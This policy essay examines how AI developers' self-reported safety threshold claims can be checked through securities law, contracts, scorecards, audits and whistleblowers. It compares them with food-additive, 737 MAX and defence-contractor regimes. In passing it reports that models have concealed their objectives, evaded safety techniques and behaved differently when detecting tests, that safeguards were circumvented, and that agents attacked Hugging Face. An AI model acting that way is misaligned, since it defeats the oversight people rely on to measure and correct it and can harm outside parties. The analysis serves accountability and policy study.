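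If the sentence appears in the prospectus for a registered share sale, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies. A buyer must show that the prospectus contained a material misstatement or omission, and that her shares came from that sale. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or meant to deceive her. The company has almost no defence, except that she already knew the truth or that her loss had another cause. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can avoid liability by proving they investigated reasonably, which gives the banks' lawyers a reason to ask for the test results before the sale.

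If the company makes the same statement in a system card after it has listed, an investor usually has to sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5. She must prove that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, and that she lost money because of the falsehood. Her first complaint must already contain facts that strongly suggest intent, so she will usually need a leak or a whistleblower. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the rule about misleading statements, so a developer that says nothing about a crossed threshold violates that part only if the omission makes something else it said misleading.

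Predictions get extra protection. Since 1995, a listed company has generally been safe from private suits over a forward-looking statement if it included meaningful warnings or if the investor can't prove the company knew the statement was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. That exclusion matters little for our sentence, which describes what a model can do now, but it would matter for a prediction such as "we expect our next model to stay below the threshold".

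The sentence is also an opinion, so the *Omnicare* ruling applies. A company can lose by leaving out important facts about the opinion's basis. It is also liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if the opinion contains a false factual claim, as in "we judge that this model, which 40 biologists tested, is below the threshold" when only 25 tested it.

The court also limited how much a company must disclose. If a company believes its conduct is lawful after six senior lawyers approve it and one junior lawyer expresses doubts, leaving out those doubts wouldn't normally mislead anyone. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably omit the doubts of one tester out of nine, but not the doubts of a majority or a warning from a government laboratory that got the opposite result.

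| Statement | Where it appears | What an investor must prove about its falsity and the company's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| "We judge that this model is below the threshold" | Prospectus | The company didn't believe it, or omitted important facts about its basis |
| The same | Later system card | As above, plus intent or recklessness |
| "Forty biologists tested this model" | Prospectus | The number is wrong |
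| "We expect our next model to stay below the threshold" | Prospectus for a first listing | As for the first statement, though specific warnings may persuade a judge to dismiss the claim |
| The same | Later quarterly report | The warnings were inadequate and the company knew that the statement was false |

### The SpaceX and Anthropic listings

Until 2026, stock market investors could buy into frontier AI only through large companies with other businesses, such as Alphabet and Meta. A false claim about one model might not matter much to Alphabet's shareholders, since most of its revenue comes from advertising. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, listed in June. Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, followed on 19 November.

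Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the range it had set, and they opened at $111.50. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the company raised about $81 billion from the offering and was raising another $26 billion privately from buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Section 11 liability could be large. Anthropic sold roughly 976 million shares in the public offering. If a false statement in the prospectus lowered the value of each share to $10 below the offering price, and all the buyers could sue, the damages would approach $10 billion, nearly 10,000 times SB 53's maximum fine. But section 11 doesn't cover any amount a buyer paid above the offering price, so a buyer who paid $107 and sold at $90 would get nothing. The private buyers generally couldn't sue under it either.

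The liability also covers only what the company said when the prospectus took effect. Anthropic's claims about models it releases in 2027 will fall under the fraud rule, which is harder for investors to use, unless the company repeats them in documents for another share sale. Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief must now certify its regular reports, but no rule requires a listed company to announce promptly that a model has crossed a safety threshold.

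### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its October filing to risk factors, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes both passages). Gadinis also points to Anthropic's admissions that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that it doesn't monitor all of its deployments.

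On weapons, Anthropic wrote that its most capable models have shown "capabilities that could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors". It called its safeguards "incomplete" and said they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also quotes these passages. Anthropic had good reason to include the words "have been". In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges that it had told investors user data might be misused when it knew this had already happened.

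Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it decides on releases case by case and may delay a model or restrict access to it. Its Frontier Red Team studies each model's ability to help cyberattackers before release, and a board committee helps oversee safety. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) adds that, under the separate Responsible Scaling Policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already pose.

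Shareholders have little say in this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control a company whose single share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. If the founders opposed a resolution demanding yearly independent audits and every other shareholder voted for it, it would fail with 49.9 per cent of the vote. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and notes that they and employees together can overrule the trust.

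Sharma explains that outside shareholders who think the trust is neglecting its duties can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least a tenth of certain voting shares for a year and throughout the lawsuit. A tenth of the whole company would have cost about $150 billion at the offering price. The requirement is somewhat lower because some shares don't count, but only the very largest investors could meet it.

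Delaware law also gives investors a way to challenge directors' decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anyone holding at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue over how directors strike that balance. But courts will generally accept an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Members of the public who might be harmed can't bring such a suit.

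Founder control may also help safety. Gadinis sets out the argument that directors elected by a trust can put the public interest first and accept a fall in the share price. A July ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, confirmed that directors of public benefit corporations must weigh other interests, while directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on shareholders' wealth. But an arrangement that protects a safety-minded chief executive from impatient investors would also protect a careless one when investors are worried.

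### Does the prospectus bind the company?

The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, led scientists and legal scholars in issuing a public statement against Anthropic's safety branding. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) quotes their central charge, that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed the statement, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

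Mowshowitz makes the narrower criticism that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company covered how AI's harms could cost shareholders money but left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover that harm.

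The critics are right that the prospectus contains hardly any promise that a shareholder could enforce. "We may delay a release" commits Anthropic to nothing. Long lists of warnings also carry little legal risk, because securities law punishes a company for understating risks to investors but seldom for overstating them. The 93-page prospectus therefore has the same problem as other vague claims, which is that it is very hard to prove false.

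But the listing did expose Anthropic to liability for inaccurate statements, and it may already have changed what the company was willing to say. In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold, which conveys an estimate just below two much better than August's "not yet by a factor of 2" did. The facts may also have changed in those two months. Anthropic is aware of the liability, since it warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. Securities law can push a developer to describe its model accurately, but it gives investors no right to a safer model.

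Some investors asked for more before the sale. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension investments, urged Anthropic to pause the listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). The city then had less than $10 million invested in the company, according to *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, which cited CNBC. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also urged caution. Anthropic went ahead with the listing, and other buyers paid more than it had first asked.

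### Lawsuits and regulators so far

As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued a frontier developer over a false threshold claim, and the SEC appears to have brought no such case. Existing cases mostly concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for false claims about using AI. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by presenting the work of human contractors as automation.

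A false threshold claim usually understates what a model can do. Investors rarely complain about that unless the hidden ability later costs the company money, through a regulator's action or a disaster. Even claims that a product is safe can be hard to challenge in court. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who alleged that the company had exaggerated the safety and abilities of its self-driving software.

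The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners, is a more useful precedent. The commission alleged in 2024 that the company had overstated how well its scanners detected weapons. Evolv paid no fine, but the settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts, which helped those customers directly and cost the company future revenue.

### What customers could put in a contract

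Customers needn't wait for a regulator to give them a way out. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, an exit. A large customer could go further and have the developer guarantee its threshold claim. The clause might read:

> The developer warrants that its threshold claim for this model, dated 9 November 2026, is accurate in all material respects. It will tell the customer within five working days if it revises the claim or learns of evidence that would require a revision. If the claim was materially false, the customer may end this contract and recover its fees for the previous six months.

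A customer who relies on such a guarantee doesn't have to prove that the developer lied or was careless. If 100 banks each paid $20 million a year, a false claim would put $1 billion of refunds at risk, about the penalty needed to deter the lie in the earlier example. The developer would also owe the refund for an honest error, so it would probably ask for a higher price or insist on the phrase "to the best of our knowledge", which would bring back most of the arguments about the developer's state of mind.

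The larger problem is that a bank gains little from a guarantee about biological weapons and would rather use its bargaining power on price and data protection. Governments are better placed to ask for such a guarantee, because they buy a lot of AI and answer to the people a weapon would hurt. A government could refuse to buy from any developer that won't let an independent auditor check its threshold claims.

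### Public scorecards

Scorecards are meant to give buyers a simple way to compare developers. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the best overall grade of seven companies, a C+. None scored above a D for its plans to control superhuman AI. A Stanford-led team publishes another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 the following May, after the team asked developers for more information, but fell to 41 in December 2025. The team had changed the criteria by then, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Still, the pressure evidently didn't produce lasting openness.

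Even a good scorecard mostly measures what companies publish, so a developer that describes its tests in detail but lies about one result could score as well as an honest developer.

Public grades should work better for restaurants than for AI models, because an inspector assigns the grades and the diner is the one who might fall ill. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that kitchens became cleaner and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, but a 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho and colleagues found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. If the benefit is doubtful for restaurants, it is unlikely to be large for AI models, whose worst risks fall on people who never chose the product.

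### Have buyers left over safety?

In the clearest case of a major customer leaving a frontier developer, the customer wanted fewer restrictions on use. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company wouldn't allow it to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Nolan reports that the company warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, stop buying or demand extra protections in their contracts. A developer watching this would learn that it can lose a very large customer by restricting how its technology is used.

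Some consumers rewarded Anthropic instead. Its Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store at the end of that month. They were reacting to a well-publicised quarrel about surveillance and weapons, which is much easier to follow than a dispute over test scores.

Buyers have also stayed after obvious failures. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and within a week the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. A year later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in that same quarter, which he attributes to the quality of the models and to complaints about how Anthropic retained customers' data. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 per cent in three months, so the comparison is rough, and some customers may have left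 OpenAI quietly. But any loss of customers over the attack was too small to outweigh what buyers thought of the products.

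## Choosing a combination of backstops

If buyers rarely leave a developer over safety, a legislature can't rely on them alone. The other backstops don't work well alone either. An employee who discovers a false claim needs an official with the staff and legal power to act on her report, and a lawsuit will probably fail if the company never recorded its results.

A company is fined only if every step succeeds, so the chances multiply. Suppose outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a false threshold claim, the government then has a 25 per cent chance of proving its case, and the fine is $400 million. Lying then costs the company $20 million on average. Doubling the fine raises that to $40 million, while doubling the fine and both chances raises it to $160 million. If the company instead keeps so few records that the chance of proof falls from 25 per cent to 1 per cent, the original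 $20 million drops to $800,000, and the fine would have to be 25 times larger to make up for it.

American regulators of food, aircraft and defence contractors have all relied on self-assessment, each with different backstops missing.

### Food additives the regulator has never heard of

Under a 1958 law, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it puts a new additive in food, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for that use. Congress meant the exception for familiar ingredients such as salt and vinegar. But companies decide for themselves whether it applies, and for nearly 70 years they have been able to do so without telling the FDA, as PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) explains.

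The test is strict on paper. The company needs evidence as good as the FDA would require for an approval, and that evidence must be generally available to experts, since they can't recognise the safety of something they know nothing about. A secret decision can hardly meet that condition, but nobody can challenge it without knowing it exists.

Since 1997 companies have been able to notify the FDA voluntarily. If the agency is satisfied, it replies that it has no questions. If it isn't, the company can withdraw the notice and still sell the substance based on its own safety judgment.

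Nobody knows how many safety decisions companies have not disclosed. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated about 1,000 in 2013. A year later the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, identified 275 substances from 56 companies that appeared to be on sale after undisclosed decisions. Even the disclosed decisions weren't independent. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. The substance was judged safe by the manufacturer's own employees in 22 per cent of cases and by employees of a consulting firm it had chosen in 13 per cent. In the rest, a panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultant made the judgment.

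In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish from Daily Harvest, and more than 130 went to hospital. The company blamed tara flour, which comes from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA had never evaluated tara flour and did not confirm that it caused the illnesses. In 2024 the agency concluded that the ingredient did not qualify as generally recognised as safe. Lawsuits followed the illnesses, but no backstop had prevented them.

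In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make notices compulsory, which Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* calls a reversal of the agency's long-standing position. The company would still judge the substance's safety itself. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?*, it could keep selling the substance while the agency reviewed the notice, and in some cases could start selling before sending one. Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* says a company that sent no notice could still sell the substance, though it might face closer scrutiny.

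The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, welcomed the proposal but complained that it has no clear enforcement mechanism and leaves a major gap for the thousands of chemicals already in food (CSPI, 2026). Companies could report those chemicals through a simpler process, at first without the safety data. According to the Food Packaging Forum, the government has also finalised a plan for assessing substances after they reach the market. But officials can't choose a substance for review if they don't know that anyone uses it.

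The public can comment on the proposal until 9 December, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances*. Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* reports that the final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply. If the FDA published the rule in July 2027, the duty to notify would begin in early 2029. Companies may also challenge the rule in court, because the FDA acknowledged in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices.

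### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew far more about the 737 MAX than the FDA knew about tara flour. It had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it, but it delegated much of the checking to employees whom Boeing selected, paid and managed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

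The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's early design let MCAS move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final design allowed 2.5 degrees and also worked at low speeds. An international panel of regulators later found that the documents Boeing submitted did not contain an evaluation of the software as a complete function. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

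Several backstops existed before the first crash. The Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's representatives had a duty to the regulator, and some of them had important evidence. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House transportation committee found that at least four of the representatives knew about the test, and found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The main aviation whistleblower law covered airlines and their contractors, and Congress did not extend it to aircraft manufacturers' employees until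 2020.

The FAA could have reviewed the software itself, but an office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives. Within the FAA, some test pilots knew that the software had become more powerful, but the staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, had asked those staff to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and they had agreed.

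Penalties for earlier failures had been small. In 2015 Boeing paid the FAA $12 million to settle a set of compliance cases, about one dollar for every $8,000 of that year's revenue. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a $244 million criminal penalty, to avoid prosecution for deceiving the FAA. A jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's former chief technical pilot, the following year.

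A major customer had also given Boeing a reason to play down the software. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which came to $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150. Customers can be a poor backstop even when the product could kill their own passengers, because their contract may give the company a financial reason to play down a risk.

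The first crash gave the FAA strong evidence of a problem, but the agency didn't find it strong enough to ground the fleet. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had already warned pilots, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which was still unfinished when a second MAX crashed the following March.

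### Defence contractors who score themselves

Defence contractors face stronger backstops than Boeing did, and the government has used most of them. Since the end of 2017, companies holding sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Since late 2020, most have also had to file a compliance score. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, down to a minimum of minus 203. Anyone who inspects the system can recalculate the score, so a false score is much easier to disprove than a false claim that security is "adequate".

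Government checks found that contractors had often not done the security work. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the contractors it tested did not consistently require strong passwords, ask users for a second proof of identity or fix known weaknesses. Its 2023 summary of several audits described similar failures. The samples were too small to estimate a rate for the whole industry.

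The False Claims Act, which covers reckless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones, has produced the clearest consequences.

| Contractor | Settlement | Main allegation | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security rules | $2.61 million |
| Penn State (2024) | $1.25 million | Missed requirements on 15 contracts and misstated when it would meet them | $250,000 |
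| MORSECORP (2025) | $4.6 million | Left a false score of 104 on file | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | $8.4 million | Used a non-compliant system on 29 contracts | $1.5 million |
| Aero Turbine and its owner (2025) | $1.75 million | Failed to protect sensitive information | None; the company reported itself |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation (2025) | $875,000 | Filed a score of 98 that did not describe a real system | $201,250 |

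The backstops worked together in MORSECORP's case. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was minus 142, but the company did not correct the score it had filed until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The filed score gave investigators a precise claim to disprove, the consultant's finding showed what the company knew, and a whistleblower with a stake in the outcome brought the case.

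These six settlements total about $26 million over four years, in an industry where some 80,000 companies handle information sensitive enough to need outside checks. The Pentagon therefore planned to replace many of the self-assessments. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, those companies would start needing a certificate from an outside assessor on 10 November 2026. On 13 July the department suspended the requirement, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*).

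*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that the CMMC programme had about 100 assessors, when experts thought it needed thousands. With 80,000 companies to certify every three years, each assessor would have had to complete about five assessments a week.

The argument about cost is less clear. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. The Pentagon had earlier estimated about $105,000 for the assessment alone. Part of the difference may be the cost of security measures that contractors were already required to have. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 responses to a Pentagon consultation, which list software, specialised systems and paperwork among the main expenses, along with assessors' fees.

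More than half of respondents supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026). By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026) and discussed restarting outside certification on a narrower scale. The Pentagon appears not to have set a new date.

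For now, CMMC relies on self-assessments and selected government checks, and the Department of War says contractors must still protect the information. Contractors can also still face False Claims Act suits over false scores, according to GRF CPAs & Advisors' *CMMC Phase II Suspended*. That makes accurate self-assessment more important, but two industry surveys suggest contractors' confidence has grown faster than their ability to prove compliance (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*).

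### The regimes compared

In this table, "on paper" means that a backstop exists but has had little visible effect on the kind of claim in question.

| Backstop | Food additives | 737 MAX before the first crash | Defence cybersecurity | AI threshold claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim on file | Absent; notices are voluntary | On paper; the filings did not assess MCAS as a whole | Used; a score out of 110 | On paper; developers choose most of the wording |
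| False-statement penalties | On paper | On paper; earlier fines were small | Used | On paper; no announced penalty under SB 53 |
| Outside audits | Absent | On paper; the FAA delegated most reviews | Used for a few firms; compulsory certification suspended | Used by invitation; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Insiders who report | On paper; protection but no award | On paper; representatives stayed silent | Used, with awards | On paper; partial protection and no award |
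| Lawsuits | Used, after illnesses | Absent; there were no victims yet | Used, mostly by whistleblowers | On paper; current suits concern other conduct |
| Investors and customers | On paper; food makers can question suppliers | On paper; one contract rewarded the wrong answer | On paper; the Pentagon can withhold contracts | On paper; no known shareholder suit |

The AI column looks most like Boeing's before the crashes, in that many backstops are available but few have been used on the claims that matter. But AI developers publish more than food companies have to, and outside evaluators have already criticised some of the developers' conclusions.

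The defence column has the most backstops in use, and it is the only one in which the government regularly proved claims false without waiting for people to die or fall ill. This shows that government lawyers can expose a false claim when the claim is precise and a paid insider helps them, but not that most contractors are honest.

### What to build first

The cases suggest an order for building a regime, based on what each backstop needs from the others.

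1. **Claims and records.** The legislature should require developers to set the trigger result before each test, file the claim in a fixed form and keep the raw outputs. This costs little, and a modest fine for missing records can start on the first day.
2. **An office that can act.** Somebody in government must be able to read a test result, demand the records and order a correction. The FAA had an estimate of future crashes and still hesitated, so the office also needs a rule about when it must act.
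3. **Protection and awards for insiders.** These should cover contractors and outside evaluators, and the office should be ready before the state invites people to risk their careers.
4. **Independently assigned audits.** The state should begin with a few claims and expand as it trains auditors. It should assign auditors independently from the start, because Gujarat's results show what happens when companies choose, and changing the system later would mean fighting both the auditors and their clients.
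5. **Large penalties, with a discount for prompt correction.** If these come before a required form of claim, developers will mostly respond by writing vaguely.
6. **Legal protection for developers that pass an audit.** This should wait until back-checks show that the auditors are reliable, because companies will resist losing it.

Legislators can rarely follow this sequence. They often get only one chance to act, usually after a scandal, and penalties are easier to pass than budgets. They can still enact every measure at once and have some take effect later, as Illinois has done with its audits. The Pentagon's experience suggests tying the start date for compulsory audits to the number of qualified auditors, because a deadline that nobody can meet gives opponents a good reason to suspend the whole requirement.

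### When to stop trusting the company's answer

Sometimes a regulator should replace self-assessment instead of adding another backstop. The clearest sign is that independent checks keep finding errors, nearly all in the company's favour. If honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt the company, ten in a row would help it only about once in 1,000 times. A regulator that sees such a run should be able to replace self-assessment without proving that anyone lied.

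Changing the rule is another warning sign, especially when a company loosens a threshold shortly before one of its models would cross it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contends that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. Some of those changes had good technical reasons, as with the tests Anthropic dropped. But a company that is free to change its own rules can loosen them whenever a model would break them, so it never has to lie about whether it complied.

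The choice also depends on the kind of harm. If the first proof that a safety claim is false is likely to be a crash or an epidemic, the regulator should act before it has proof. It should take over the assessment after a serious near miss, or when it finds that insiders knew of a danger and said nothing. It should also take over when its own staff can no longer follow the company's reasoning, though it will have to hire people who can.

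The change can be partial and temporary. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX planes. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them every other week, with the FAA issuing them in the weeks between. An AI regulator could leave routine claims with the developer and decide only claims about weapons where the result is close to the trigger threshold. If its decisions matched the developer's own judgments for two years, it could return some of those decisions to the developer.

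### The dispute over AI

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argued in October 2026 that lawmakers should begin with compulsory disclosure because detailed rules can't keep pace with the technology. Recent events give his argument some support. Developers have replaced their own tests within months of writing them, and a legislature would have been slower. If a government wrote a poor test into law, it could make every developer pass the test and still miss the real danger. Published documents have also let outsiders find faults. The Midas Project used OpenAI's framework to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, and METR used Anthropic's risk reports to dispute Anthropic's reasoning.

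Others on this side of the debate would rely on voluntary government testing. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that more confrontational regulation "would have been disastrous" and that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation can warn officials of dangers without a licensing system. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also cites the centre's pre-release tests as an existing building block. But a developer is most likely to withdraw from voluntary testing when the results are bad.

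The Carnegie Endowment's November report defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, but says the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Ziosi argues that California must build up organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. According to the report, the details of implementation, such as how specific a safety framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape California's oversight for years. Requiring somebody outside the company to check its claims goes further than disclosure, but still leaves the company to design its own risk management.

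Eight days later, California's Government Operations Agency recommended taking part of that job away from companies. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the plan. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a bill with yearly audits and a shutdown requirement, now accuses President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". SB 53, which Newsom signed, also leaves the threshold judgment to companies.

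Similar proposals exist at the federal level. ARI proposes keeping each company's safety framework but holding it to federal minimum standards, with independent checks. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article that takes a different position from the one above, says transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". It calls for independent "crash tests" of the models, with the government setting the acceptable level of risk.

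The three positions are closer than they appear, since Bailey presents disclosure as a beginning and the Carnegie report expects further laws. They differ mainly over whether anyone outside the companies knows enough to set a good standard now. Outsiders probably know enough to set standards for procedure, because a state doesn't need to know which biology test is best to require a developer to set its trigger in advance and keep its results. It is less certain that they know enough to set the threshold itself, because experts who had seen the same confidential evidence disagreed over whether Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold.

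Cost is a weak objection when there are only about six large developers. If each made four threshold claims for each of four releases a year, there would be 96 claims in all. At 290 hours per claim, the sampling scheme described earlier would need about 16 full-time people. Assessing every threshold at each developer once a year would take about 15 more, if each assessment lasted as long as METR's autumn study of Anthropic. At $500,000 a person, the whole programme would cost around $16 million a year, or less than $3 million per developer. Delay could cost a developer much more. METR's study took eleven weeks, and waiting that long before every release would be a heavy burden, so most checks would have to run during development or after release. Small companies would also need lighter rules, as the complaints from defence contractors show.

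The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit who sees the evidence than to keep it from all outsiders. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 already exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from the state's public records law. California could protect auditors' working papers in the same way.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Thirty-one people is a small number, but they must understand biology or cybersecurity as well as AI, accept less than a developer would pay, and have no close ties to the companies. The careers of the Carnegie report's contributors illustrate how small the field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers and a leader of the 2025 California study, now works at Anthropic. Another writer has joined the state office that receives developers' safety reports, a third works for the evaluator Transluce, and an adviser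 has moved to OpenAI. None of this is improper, but a state that barred everyone with such connections might struggle to staff one audit. The state could start by training people from the national laboratories and universities, and require auditors to wait a year or two before joining a company they have audited.

Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that fear reasonable. California could limit the power to specific dangers, require the official to give written reasons, and let a judge review the order within a few days. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to create the power.
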